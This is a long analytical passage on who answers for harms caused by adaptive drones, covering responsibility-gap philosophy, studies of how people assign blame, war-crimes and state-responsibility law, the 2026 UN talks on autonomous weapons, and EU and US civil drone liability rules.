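Some of these replies do not address each other's points because they concern different kinds of responsibility. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes four gaps with different causes.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | A person whom others can fairly blame | A drone falls although everyone took care |
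| Moral accountability | People who understand what they did with the system and can explain it to others | A pilot cannot say why the drone left its route |
| Public accountability | An explanation that citizens can obtain from public bodies | The police cannot say why their drone filmed a garden |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duties beforehand and are able and willing to act on them | The developer and the company each assume that the other checks the motors |

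Matthias was concerned with culpability. Kiener's answerability is closer to moral accountability, so it could be fully achieved and still leave nobody to blame. A general who resigns might satisfy the desire for a culprit, but citizens would know no more about why the drone attacked. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore reject simple solutions, and they also reject the views that responsibility gaps are inevitable or unreal. They recommend designing for meaningful human control, in the sense of tracking and tracing.

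For adaptive drones, the gap in active responsibility probably deserves the most attention, because people can close it before the flight. It also tends to cause the other gaps. For example, if nobody knows that checking the motors is their job, nobody will keep the records needed to explain what happened.

### Too many people, or the wrong one

A harm may look like a responsibility gap because so many people contributed to it, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that the more complex a system is, the harder it is to say who is responsible when something goes wrong. But that difficulty may be purely practical. There is a true gap only if an investigator with every log, email and test report would still find nobody responsible, rather than several people who each bear a share of the responsibility.

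Small deviations can together push a drone outside its specification without anyone breaking a rule. Suppose a drone hovers at 55% of its maximum command and its specification allows up to 70%. The motor supplier delivers motors 10% weaker than nominal, the operating company uses old batteries that reduce thrust by another 10%, and a customer's parcel makes the drone 10% heavier. Each deviation is within its own tolerance and would raise the hover command to only about 61% on its own, but together they raise it to 75%, which exceeds the limit.

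The drone is over its limit even though nobody exceeded a tolerance. Someone is still responsible, because someone should have checked whether the tolerances fit together. This is normally the integrator's task. If the project never assigned it to anyone, the managers who divided up the work are responsible for leaving it out.

Blame can also fall on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this the moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the human operator may take the blame, which protects the technology and its makers, even though the operator had little control over what happened. Longo expects the same in disaster response with drone swarms, where people tend to blame the operator nearest the system unless the organisation has clearly assigned responsibility to roles.

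Adaptive drones can easily create crumple zones, because a late alarm can leave the pilot formally in control of an aircraft that may be impossible to save. If the log shows a human command in the last three seconds, the accident can look like pilot error.

Giving a person the final decision does not remove this problem. Sparrow describes a fighter pilot who fires at an icon because the software has marked it as hostile. The pilot makes the decision but has no independent way to check the information. If the software was wrong, an investigator who stops at the pilot, the last human in the chain, may miss the person most at fault.

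### Three harms from adaptive drones

Suppose an authority has approved a delivery drone for winds of up to 12 metres a second. In a wind of 10, a sudden gust pushes the drone into a balcony, injuring a man. The motors were sound and the controller adapted just as it had in the tests. Nobody could have foreseen or prevented this particular injury, so the premise about missing control and foresight is true of it. But the company and the authority did have foresight and control over the risk, because they knew that gusts would cause occasional collisions and decided that the flights were worth it.

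Nobody may be to blame for the man's injury, but by Himmelreich's test this is not a responsibility gap, because a skilled pilot flying by hand and caught by the same gust would not have been to blame either. On Kiener's view, the company would still owe the man an answer. The adaptation makes almost no difference to this case, provided the tests covered it.

In the case of the drone that falls because adaptive control masked its worn motors, the premise holds for the pilot but not for the developer. The pilot saw a level aircraft and had no time to react. Developers, however, have known about masking since the X-15, and an alarm based on the hover command could have prevented the accident.

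Champagne rejects a comparison between autonomous machines and an arrow that goes astray. He argues that such machines can surprise us even when they are working properly. A controller that hides wear does function as designed, but the effect follows from that design, so it is harder for the developer to claim ignorance.

How much blame the company shares depends on what the developer told it. If the manual warned that level flight does not prove the motors are sound and required an inspection every 50 hours, a company that skipped the inspections is at fault. If the manual did not mention masking, the company never gained the control that, on Matthias's account, a manual is supposed to transfer. A true responsibility gap would remain only if the motors failed in a way that neither an inspection nor a reasonable alarm could have revealed.

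The argument is strongest for harms that no single drone produces. Suppose a swarm of 20 drones is searching a flooded town, and each is programmed to land on the nearest open ground when its battery runs low. Cold weather drains the batteries, eight drones head for the same school field within a minute, and two of them collide above a group of evacuees. The collision happened even though every drone followed its rule, and it isn't described anywhere in the code.

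Even here, the developer could have foreseen the kind of accident. A rule that sends every drone to the nearest open ground will sometimes send several to the same place, and a simulation with 20 weak batteries would probably have shown this. A swarm of 200 has too many possible cases to simulate, so it is true that nobody could foresee nearly any particular outcome, and this may be true of some kinds of outcome too. But the people who launch the swarm know they cannot predict it in detail. If they fly it above a crowded town without any limit shown to hold for the whole swarm, they are reckless, because they know they don't understand the danger. If they keep it above empty fields and it still harms someone in a way no expert had thought of, there may be nobody to blame.

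The case becomes harder if the eight drones belong to two organisations. Each may have simulated its own swarm thoroughly without knowing the other's landing rule. It is more useful to treat this apparent gap in responsibility as a gap in control, because whoever coordinates the airspace, such as the head of the rescue operation, can close it by assigning separate landing areas. After the first such accident, failing to do so would be negligent.

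### How people assign blame

Psychologists and philosophers have also tested whom people blame. In *AI in the Sky* (2019), Bertram Malle and colleagues report three surveys about a missile strike on a terrorist compound, which would endanger a child. Participants read about a human drone pilot, an AI system or an autonomous drone that had to either launch the missile or cancel the strike and risk a terrorist attack. 72% of participants were comfortable making moral judgements about the AI system, but only 51% about the drone.

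Participants who were comfortable judging the machines held them to the same norm as the pilot, and more than 80% said that the strike should go ahead. However, the pattern of blame differed between the pilot and the machines. The researchers suggest that participants less readily saw a machine as part of a social structure, such as a chain of command, that could justify its decision. The results about norms provide little evidence about the 49% who declined to judge the drone, and who may be the people who agree with Sparrow that a machine cannot be responsible.

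Markus Kneer and Markus Christen tested Sparrow's scenario on participants from the United States, Japan and Germany in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (2024). Participants were quite willing to hold the autonomous weapon morally responsible, and they partly excused the humans who worked with it. If juries reason the same way, an army or a company could reduce the blame it receives by using a more autonomous drone, which would be a bad incentive whether or not the philosophical argument is right.

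In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) asked participants about fatal accidents in cars that a human and a machine controlled together. If only one of them made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the human or the machine. If both made errors, participants blamed the machine less than the human. The finding fits Elish's crumple zone, although judgements about a driver may not apply to a pilot who watches a drone from 10 kilometres away.

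These findings don't settle who is actually responsible. Participants judge a short story whose facts the researchers have fixed, while in a real case the hard part is often finding out who knew about the worn motor. Some participants may also blame a machine because they imagine it has feelings or free will. *Responsibility gaps and technology* identifies a deeper disagreement about how much reactive attitudes, such as resentment and gratitude, matter to a theory of responsibility. If being responsible means being a fitting target of resentment, people's reactions are clearly relevant. But resentment can be widespread without being fitting. For example, if most people blame a pilot whose warning appeared only after the crash, they are mistaken about what the pilot could have done.

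## Who answers for military drones

A court can hold a person or a state responsible only if the case against them meets a legal test, whoever the public blames. Suppose an operator finds a military truck on an armed drone's video feed and marks it for attack. Jamming cuts the operator's link to the drone, and smoke hides the truck for a few seconds. The drone's tracker, which updates its stored picture of the target during flight, switches to a civilian lorry, and the drone kills the family of four inside.

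A mistake like this can be lawful. IHL forbids attackers to aim at civilians and requires them to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, but an attacker who does both can still make an honest mistake. In August 2021 an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul, seven of them children, after US forces had watched an aid worker's car for about eight hours and mistaken him for a bomber. The Air Force's inspector general found errors but no violation of the law of war.

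Suppose also that the drone's manual warned that nobody had tested the updating in smoke, and explained how to switch it off. The commander had read this and could see the smoke, but he left the updating on because it usually improves the hit rate. He would have lost little by switching it off. He failed to take a feasible precaution, which makes the strike unlawful even though nobody wanted to kill the family.

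### The state

A state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. The usual reference is a set of articles that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted in 2001. Under Article 4, the conduct of any state organ, including the army, counts as the state's own. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026), a paper about autonomous cyber weapons, points out that attribution then does not depend on who or what carried out the attack. Under Article 7, the conduct still counts as the state's if the organ exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions. The state therefore can't avoid attribution by showing that the tracker departed from its orders.

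Adaptation causes more trouble in proving the breach. The claimant has to show what the army knew about the tracker before the launch and what else it could have done. The army holds that evidence, and the explosion destroyed whatever the tracker had stored. If the manual is secret too, the army can say that the software failed in a way nobody could have anticipated, and the claimant cannot check.

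Attribution becomes difficult if a militia launched the drone and a foreign state only supplied it. Under Article 8, the state is then responsible only if it instructed, directed or controlled the militia's conduct. In its 1986 *Nicaragua* judgment, the International Court of Justice required effective control of the particular operation. As Malik and colleagues note, it was not enough to finance, organise and equip a force, select its targets and plan an operation as a whole. A state could therefore train the drone's recognition software, load its list of target types and send weekly updates, and still not be responsible for what the militia did with it. One could argue that whoever writes the software that picks the target controls the attack more closely than any planner did in the 1980s, but that argument would be new.

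Even if a state is responsible, it may never pay the family. It owes reparation for the breach, but another state normally has to claim that reparation, and the family's own government may have other priorities. The family usually can't sue the responsible state in another country's courts either. In 2012 the International Court of Justice held that Germany was immune from suits in Italy over war crimes its forces had committed there during the Second World War.

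### The operator and the commander

Criminal law requires much more proof of what people were thinking. The Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians. Under Article 30, a person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. In the 2014 *Lubanga* appeal, the judges interpreted this awareness as virtual certainty.

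The operator marked a military truck and had no reason to expect anything else, so he is not guilty. The commander knew there was a risk, but that falls far short of virtual certainty. He might be easier to convict under the standard used by the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY). In the *Galić* case of 2003, its trial judges held that recklessness, but not negligence, was sufficient for the crime of attacking civilians. A prosecutor would then need to prove that the commander recognised the danger of attacking in smoke and accepted it. The manual's specific warning helps to prove this. If the manual had said only that the tracker "adapts to changing conditions", the commander could plausibly say that he expected the adaptation to make the attack safer.

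Statistics on a drone's errors are of limited use to a prosecutor. Suppose the drone hits a civilian vehicle in 1 of every 500 attacks, and a commander orders 2,500 attacks in a year. The chance of at least one such hit is more than 99%, so he can be virtually certain that civilians will die. But the court tries him for a particular attack, and the risk in that attack was 0.2%.

His position changes if he receives reports of several such hits and leaves the setting as it is. Judges can infer an intention to attack civilians from the means a person chooses. The ICTY convicted Milan Martić, a leader of the Croatian Serbs, over rocket attacks on Zagreb in 1995, relying partly on the fact that the rockets could not hit specific targets from where they were fired. A tracker's known tendency to lose its target in smoke could support a similar inference, but only if prosecutors can show that the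 commander knew about it. If the tracker also keeps what it learns from one flight to the next, he can argue that the earlier errors came from what was in effect different software.

Command responsibility seems at first to offer an easier way to hold someone responsible. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander is criminally responsible for crimes by forces under his effective control if the crimes resulted from his failure to control the forces properly, he knew or should have known about the crimes, and he did not take all necessary and reasonable measures within his power to prevent or repress them or to submit the matter to the competent authorities. That a commander "should have known" is much easier to prove than intent.

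Malik and colleagues warn against relying too much on this rule. In the *Blaškić* case, the ICTY's appeals judges rejected a negligence standard for the tribunal's version of the rule and required information that put the commander on notice. The ICC's wording is broader, so a prosecutor could still argue negligence there. But software that switches targets in a second may give a commander no information until the harm is done. Malik and colleagues also quote the *Blaškić* judges as saying that knowledge of "any kind of risk, however low, does not suffice". That passage is about people who order an act, for whom the judges required awareness of a substantial likelihood that a crime would follow. It is therefore more relevant to the commander with the drone, who ordered the attack himself.

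A more basic obstacle is that Article 28 covers crimes committed by the commander's forces, and in this case no subordinate committed one, because the operator lacked the intent and a drone cannot have it. Malik and colleagues propose testing whether the commander should have known what kinds of acts the system would carry out, but this test does not address the need for a subordinate's crime. As an army transfers more decisions from soldiers to software, there are fewer subordinates whose crimes could make a commander liable.

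The remaining option is ordinary military law, which lawyers sometimes overlook in this debate. Many armed forces can discipline or court-martial an officer for neglect of duty without proving a war crime. Such a charge would suit an officer who ignored a warning in the manual, but the army decides whether to bring it.

### The developer

The developer is even less likely to face a criminal court. Under the Rome Statute, helping someone commit a war crime is punishable if the helper acts for the purpose of facilitating it, and a company that prints a warning in its manual is unlikely to have that purpose. A civil suit for a defective product seems more realistic, but American law, which covers many of the largest manufacturers, limits such suits in two ways.

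One limit on suppliers' liability comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a Marine helicopter pilot who drowned because he could not open the escape hatch. The US Supreme Court held that a military supplier is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government about dangers that only the supplier knew of.

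The other limit concerns combat. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner carrying 290 people. Relatives sued the government and the makers of the ship's Aegis air defence system. A federal appeals court rejected both sets of claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992). Congress had barred damages suits over the armed forces' combat activities, and the court reasoned that allowing a suit against the makers over the same combat would undermine that choice. The family in the lorry would probably lose for the same reason, whether or not the tracker adapts.

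Adaptation matters more under *Boyle*. The family could argue that the government never approved precise specifications for the picture the tracker was following when it struck, since that picture did not exist until a few seconds earlier. The company would reply that the government approved the rule for updating the picture, and that the rule worked as specified. This reply is fairly convincing for a fixed rule that engineers tested within limits, but weaker for software that learned from months of missions, because the government may have approved little more than the fact that it learns.

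The family would need the specification, the test results and the code to argue any of this. Companies protect these as trade secrets, and governments often classify them. At the UN talks on 4 September, Türkiye asked for the record to include its understanding that nothing in the final report requires anyone to share source code or training data, according to the UN transcript.

### The evidence from Libya

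All these tests depend on someone being able to establish what the drone did. The best-known case from a real war shows how hard that is. In March 2021, the UN Security Council's Panel of Experts on Libya described fighting in 2020, when forces of the internationally recognised government pursued Khalifa Haftar's retreating troops. The panel wrote that drones and autonomous weapons such as the Turkish Kargu-2 had hunted down their convoys. It said the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, a capability it called "fire, forget and find".

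The panel described what the weapon could do and said that forces had used it, but did not identify any attack made in autonomous mode or anyone killed in one. Many newspapers still took the panel's account to mean that a drone had killed people on its own for the first time. The manufacturer's chief executive said that the drone cannot attack unless an operator presses a button.

| What a court would have to know | What the panel's report offers |
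|---|---|
| Kargu-2 drones were in Libya | Good evidence, including photographs |
| One of them struck particular people | A general account of attacks on convoys |
| Nobody was controlling it at the time | A statement about how the drones were programmed |
| The software chose the target | Nothing beyond the described capability |

The panel was monitoring an arms embargo, so it only needed to show that the drones had reached Libya. A criminal court would also need the other three facts. The problem extends beyond Libya. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public information often leaves it unclear how far people were involved in individual attacks. The drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 left better evidence because its computer was unencrypted and Ukrainian specialists could read it. An army can make such evidence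 harder to recover by encrypting its drones' computers.

### War torts

If nobody had the intent that a war crime requires, the state could still be made to pay, as the American legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed in a 2016 article. She uses the term "war tort" for a serious violation of IHL for which the state is responsible and must pay, whether or not any individual is guilty of a crime. She compared autonomous weapons to the machines of the Industrial Revolution, which injured so many people without anyone's malice that courts developed modern tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs.

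This fits the family's case well because they would not need to prove what the commander was thinking, and the state has more money than he does. It also gives the army a reason to test its drones. Suppose a state must pay $1 million for each civilian it kills unlawfully, and testing in smoke costs $3 million. If the tests prevent only the four deaths in this family, they save the state $1 million.

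By the same arithmetic, if the tests cost $5 million, the state would save money by skipping them and paying the family. Payments can become a routine expense, without the condemnation that a criminal conviction carries. Crootof's proposal can meet this objection only if war crimes trials continue alongside it for people who act with intent, as she wants.

Her 2016 proposal also leaves out people like the victims in Kabul, since the inspector general found no violation there. In 2022 she argued for compensating civilians harmed by lawful attacks too. Claimants would then not have to prove a breach, which is the part of a claim that adaptation weakens most. The family would still have to prove whose drone it was, and states would have to agree to pay for lawful acts, which few have shown any interest in doing.

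### Telling the legislature within 72 hours

Malik and colleagues worry instead that a state may know exactly who authorised an autonomous weapon and never tell its citizens. They propose that the government notify a legislative oversight committee within 72 hours of authorising an offensive system that can act without human approval of each engagement. The notice would confirm that the government has identified who deployed the system and who commands it, and that someone has assessed proportionality. It would also describe the intended targets and the foreseeable harm to others. The committee would then publish a redacted summary.

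Malik and colleagues recognise that a ministry could satisfy this with a few empty sentences, so they propose letting the committee question, in closed session, the technical staff who carried out the review. Keeping a false story consistent among several people under questioning is harder than writing a false document. The idea is sensible, but they admit they know of no direct test. They also mention a political science finding that legislators tend to neglect this kind of laborious inspection and prefer to wait until somebody raises an alarm.

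Secrecy laws are a larger obstacle. Malik and colleagues compared oversight bodies in Britain, the United States, India, Germany, France and Australia, and concluded that at most one of them could lawfully receive such a notice today. The laws that give a committee access to secret material often also bar it from information about current operations. India's defence committee has no comparable right to classified briefings, and states without independent oversight have no body to notify.

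The proposal concerns cyber weapons, which governments authorise one operation at a time. It would be harder to apply to drones. If an army authorises 200 drone attacks a day and the committee spends two hours on each, the committee would need 400 hours of hearings for every day of war. A practical version would require one notice when a commander first allows a type of drone to learn in flight in a given area.

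The notice also comes at the wrong time to report adaptation, because it describes what the government authorised, which in the example was an attack on a military truck. It could be complete and truthful without mentioning the lorry. A committee that wants to know about unexpected adaptation needs a second notice whenever a drone strikes something nobody authorised.

### The American directive

The United States already has some rules that resemble this proposal. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A 2018 US government paper described "appropriate" as a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons and even between functions of one weapon. The policy requires people to decide how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but they do not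 have to control it by hand.

Two of its provisions are relevant to adaptation. If a weapon's operating state changes, for instance because of machine learning, the department must test it again. And if a weapon cannot complete an attack within the time, area and other limits its commander intended, it must stop the attack or request an operator's input before continuing.

Because an operator marked the truck, the Pentagon would probably class the drone in the example as semi-autonomous. It would then not need the approval by senior officials that autonomous weapons require, even though its software ended up choosing the target. The rule on retesting does not help much either. A tracker that changes its picture ten times a second cannot go back to the test range after each change, so the rule makes sense only for changes that last beyond one flight.

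The directive is an internal policy, so the family could not sue over a breach of it, but it does make some people answerable to Congress. The deputy secretary of defense may waive the senior review for urgent military need, but the department must now notify Congress of each waiver. It must also report every year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. The January 2023 version was still in force when the Congressional Research Service described it in March 2026. The White House has ordered a review of the directive, and the secretary of defense must by law tell the defence committees about any change within 30 days.

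### What the UN group adopted

The talks in Geneva come closest to a common international standard. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that decide by consensus. On 4 September 2026, the group of governmental experts (GGE on LAWS) adopted a non-binding set of elements for a possible instrument. The table compares the draft the group published in December 2025 with what participants said about the adopted report. Most of their statements come from an automatic United Nations transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week.

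| Subject | December 2025 draft | Adopted report, as participants describe it |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" is necessary for compliance with the law | Still necessary; according to Italy, people may exercise it directly or indirectly |
| Unforeseeable effects | A ban on using LAWS if people cannot anticipate and limit the effects as IHL requires | Brazil says the text falls short of recognising this ban |
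| Changes to the mission | No significant change by the system without human intervention | France lists this among the missing elements |
| Modified weapons | A review after significant modifications | France and the United States list this as unfinished |
| Responsibility | People and states remain responsible, because responsibility cannot pass to machines | Measures on responsibility and accountability remain |

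France's remark suggests that negotiators may have cut or weakened the mission-parameters clause in the last few hours before the adoption, after Türkiye had discussed it as paragraph 36(d).

States had already accepted in the guiding principles of 2019, before these drafts, that responsibility cannot pass to machines. Under this principle, neither the army nor the commander may blame the drone, but the principle does not establish which human is responsible. In the example, everybody could agree with it and still blame somebody else. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026), the campaign coalition's comment on the draft's accountability section, welcomed the principle but argued that responsibility can be meaningful only if people have meaningful control over the weapon.

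Human Rights Watch had urged the group to put "human" before both "judgement" and "control". The request seems to have failed, since Brazil, the United States and Türkiye all refer to "control and human judgment" in the final text. A state could now claim that a software limit provides the control and that a person provides the human judgement at the planning stage. Türkiye also stated that the phrase sets no new legal standard and does not require constant direct human control.

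### Four words that disappeared

The July draft required LAWS to be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Human Rights Watch reports that the final version contains none of these terms, and says that Russia, the United States and other states weakened widely supported provisions. Brazil complained that all previous versions had included predictability, reliability and traceability. In fact, the December draft does not mention them, but they were in the text that most delegations had expected to adopt.

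The ICRC saw this paragraph as a way to put the ban on indiscriminate attacks into practice. An army that cannot predict what a weapon will hit cannot direct it at a military target. Mexico told the group that predictability, explainability and traceability are the foundation for human control and accountability, according to another United Nations transcript.

On 3 September the Chair reported that some delegations did not regard these as agreed terms of IHL or as having a shared meaning. The United Nations transcript of that day shows that he tried to save the paragraph by explaining the terms. The objection has some force for explainability, since engineers disagree about what counts as explaining the output of a neural network. It is much less convincing for traceability, because a rule could require the drone to record what the operator marked, each later change to the stored picture,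 and the moment the link failed. In the example, the operator might take the blame without those records, which would show that the operator marked a military truck and that the software moved to the lorry.

### The November decision

The treaty's Seventh Review Conference, which ended in the early hours of 21 November, had to decide the next step. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that it open negotiations. The United States proposed five years of talks about non-binding guidelines, and Russia held up the first day by objecting to the agenda, according to KIOS. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reports that the compromise is to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028.

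Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* quotes the conference's president as saying that some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate". The expert group may recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including a binding protocol, but states have not committed to one. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said the path to a binding instrument was "still open", Anews reports.

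According to Human Rights Watch, 76 states supported negotiations by September, including 70 of the treaty's 128 parties, a majority. Under the consensus rule, any one of the other 58 could have stopped them.

At the September preparatory meeting, Russia said it saw no convincing arguments for additional restrictions. In its view, IHL applies fully, autonomous weapons can reduce the harm that war does to civilians, and each state should decide for itself how humans control them. Some autonomous weapons may reduce that harm. For example, a drone that breaks off when it loses its target could be safer than an artillery shell. But reducing the average number of deaths does not determine who answers for those that still occur, and letting each state set its own standard of control also lets it judge its own conduct.

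The United States praised the agreed text on control and human judgement, but said that states needed more time to work out how existing IHL applies and when to review modified systems. It suggested specialised subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. These would be useful for adaptive drones, because no one has settled which software changes call for a new review. But that is not a reason to make the result non-binding, since the same experts could do this work in treaty negotiations.

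Austria feared that differing national interpretations would undermine the law, and said that another round of discussion would not solve what the group had failed to solve in its last week. New Zealand argued that a binding instrument would create common standards and strengthen compliance. Singapore shares the long-term goal but answered that a treaty would hardly be effective if the states with the most advanced weapons did not join.

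The 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines gives some support to both sides. The United States, Russia and China never joined, yet the legal trade in these mines almost stopped. But in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced that they were leaving because of the threat from Russia.

The ICRC wants a binding treaty because of the risks it sees in the weapons themselves. Its *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) argues that users will probably not know who or what a weapon will strike, or when and where. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports that after the conference, the ICRC contrasted this unpredictability with the predictable path of a bullet. In its August working paper, the ICRC asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because it could hardly imagine a realistic combat situation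 in which they would not create a serious risk of violations, for instance against wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also feared that police forces and criminals would acquire them.

### Is existing law enough?

The strike on the lorry is already unlawful under IHL, because the commander neglected a feasible precaution, and the rules on state responsibility attribute it to his state. Russia is right to that extent, and some reports of the conference go too far in describing autonomous weapons as unregulated. A new treaty that only repeated these rules would not help the family.

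The ICRC's two main additions would not have saved them either. The drone was not designed to target people, and the operator marked a military truck, which is a military objective by nature, before the tracker went wrong. An adaptive drone can comply with both additions at launch and still hit a bus, though they would prevent other kinds of harm.

Existing law has more specific gaps. It does not set out how much testing an adaptive tracker needs before an attack counts as lawful, so a commander and a judge may disagree widely about what was feasible. It does not expressly require anyone to record how a weapon changed during flight, and it gives victims hardly any forum in which to demand those records. Rules on testing in realistic conditions, changes to the mission and traceability would largely close these gaps, and the July draft contained all three. The first two would also have given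 the commander a clear instruction about the smoke.

Such rules would help most if they were binding. In March, Stop Killer Robots asked the group, in *Box IV* (2026), to delete the words "in addition to their legal obligations" from the section on testing and training, so that these measures could become legal duties. While they are only recommendations, an army that skips the smoke test breaks no rule about testing, and the family has to argue from the general duty of precaution.

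### Investigations that stay secret

States already have a duty to investigate suspected war crimes by their own forces. The December draft would have gone further, requiring effective internal mechanisms to investigate, report and act on any incident with lethal autonomous weapons systems that may involve a violation of international humanitarian law. Because these mechanisms would be internal, outsiders could expect less from them. On 3 September the Chair said he had reduced one of the last paragraphs, probably the one containing this requirement, to its essence, "without dictating or interfering in internal matters".

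Internal military investigators can still read classified code, question the commander and compare the drone's settings with the manual. They can have the updating switched off across the fleet the next morning, which may save more lives than a trial years later. They can also refer the commander for prosecution.

For the family, however, a secret finding is almost the same as no finding. In Bovens's terms, the army is both the actor and the forum. After the Kabul strike, the Pentagon first called the attack righteous and admitted the mistake only after journalists had examined the scene and the victim's movements. It punished nobody and kept its reports classified, and the New York Times had to sue to obtain redacted pages of one of them. Journalists in that case could interview neighbours and study camera footage from the aid worker's office, but a tracker that changes its stored picture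 in a cloud of smoke leaves nothing for them to find.

Governments have reason to keep some details secret, since an enemy who learns that smoke confuses the drone's tracker will use smoke. But most of what the family needs to know would not reveal such weaknesses. The army could publish that the drone struck a target nobody had authorised, that its software had changed the target after the link failed, and that the commander had been warned about this. It could also publish what happened to the commander afterwards. An outside judge with a security clearance could confirm that the account matches the logs.

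Secrecy also does harm that armies tend to underestimate. The same tracker may be on drones in ten other countries. If the first army fixes its own fleet and keeps the report secret, the other ten armies will keep launching their drones in smoke, unaware of the fault.

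## Who answers for civil drones

Armies can keep drone faults secret, but civil aviation agencies publish many of their investigations so that other companies can fix the same faults. Someone injured by a civil drone also has a better chance of compensation than the family in the lorry.

Suppose the parcel drone with the worn motor falls on the woman on the pavement and breaks her hip. Treatment and lost income cost her €60,000. She doesn't know why the drone fell, and its data belong to the company that flew it.

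### The claim against the operating company

Her easiest claim is usually against that company. EU aviation rules cover safety and leave most questions of compensation for harm on the ground to national law. In Germany, the keeper of an aircraft must pay for injuries from an accident in its operation, up to a cap, even if nobody was careless. France has a similar rule. The woman only has to prove that the company's drone hit her and what the injury cost, so whether the controller was adaptive doesn't affect this claim.

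The drone's adaptation matters later, when the company or its insurer tries to recover the money from the manufacturer. In most American states it matters from the start, because the woman would normally have to prove that someone was careless, and the company could reply that the drone flew level until the last seconds and that its staff had no warning.

| Who | Main duty | What a claim is likely to depend on |
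|---|---|---|
| Remote pilot | Check the drone before the flight and end the flight if it becomes dangerous | Whether the screen showed the weak motor |
| Operating company | Maintain the drone, train staff, keep to the authorisation | In Germany and France, only whether its drone caused the injury |
| Manufacturer | Make a safe product and warn about its limits | Whether hiding motor wear without an alarm is a defect |
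| Software supplier | Supply code that is safe in this drone | Whether the code made the whole drone unsafe |
| Aviation authority | Examine the evidence and set conditions | Whether national law allows the claim at all |

Claims against the authority rarely succeed in the United States. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), the Supreme Court rejected claims over the government's certification of an airliner that later caught fire. It held that the law protects the agency's decisions about how thoroughly to check manufacturers' work. The woman therefore couldn't win by arguing that the authority should have asked for more tests of the adaptive controller.

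### What Europe calls an autonomous operation

Two EU regulations from 2019 divide the safety duties. Regulation 2019/945 mainly covers the drones and their manufacturers, while Regulation 2019/947 covers flights. A company that delivers parcels beyond the pilot's sight normally needs an authorisation based on a risk assessment. The riskiest flights require certification similar to that for airliners.

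Regulation 2019/947 defines an autonomous operation as one in which the drone flies "without the remote pilot being able to intervene". By this definition, the parcel drone's flight is not autonomous, because a pilot could have ordered it to land, even though software controls the motors, follows the route and hides the wear. EASA's guidance adds that a flight does not become autonomous just because the radio link fails.

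The definition therefore depends only on whether the pilot can intervene, regardless of whether the pilot has any reason to. The pilot must end a flight that could endanger people, but may not know that the flight is dangerous.

The company must designate a remote pilot for each ordinary flight. For an autonomous operation, it must instead make sure someone has each of the pilot's responsibilities at every stage. This rule is sensible for adaptive drones because a company can't remove the pilot without reassigning the job of checking the motors. The rule doesn't specify who should get that job, so the company's own procedures become important evidence after a crash.

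### Part 108 and the move from pilot to company

American rules place more responsibility on an individual. Under Part 107, which covers most small commercial drones, the remote pilot in command is directly responsible for the flight. Companies that want to fly beyond the pilot's sight have needed waivers or exemptions. Amazon, for example, has an FAA exemption and delivers as a cargo carrier under Part 135, a set of rules originally for crewed aircraft.

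The FAA wants to replace this case-by-case system with a general rule called Part 108, which it proposed on 7 August 2025. The rule was not final in early December 2026. According to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, Congress gave the agency until 7 December, 16 months after the proposal, to finish the rule, and a White House office has been reviewing the final text since 10 July. A presidential order had set an earlier deadline of 1 February, according to FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*. The article quotes Pete Meachum, chief of staff at the Department of Transportation, as saying that the public version is "very much what's coming". His remark suggests that the main features will survive, but companies can't yet rely on any particular clause.

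Under the proposal, the company would hold a permit or, for larger or riskier operations, a certificate. It would appoint an operations supervisor for the whole business, and flight coordinators to watch the drones. None of these people would need an FAA pilot certificate.

| | EU rules | Proposed Part 108 |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to deliver beyond sight | Usually an authorisation based on a risk assessment | A permit or a certificate |
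| Person in charge of a flight | A remote pilot, or people who share the pilot's tasks in an autonomous operation | A flight coordinator, under an operations supervisor |
| Individual qualification | Training that the authorisation specifies | Training by the company, without an FAA pilot certificate |
| Evidence about the drone | Depends on the risk, up to full certification | The manufacturer declares that the drone meets accepted standards |

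Moving the duties to the company makes sense when a drone's ability to adapt hides its faults. The company decides how often to inspect the motors and sets the alarm threshold, so a regulator who threatens its permit puts pressure on the people who can prevent the next crash. Moving the duties also makes it harder to blame the accident on a pilot who had three seconds to react.

A licensed pilot has a personal reason to refuse an unsafe flight, because the FAA can take the licence away. A flight coordinator with no licence to lose is less independent of an employer who wants the parcels delivered. A company could compensate by giving coordinators the right to ground a drone without a manager's consent and by recording each time a manager overrules them.

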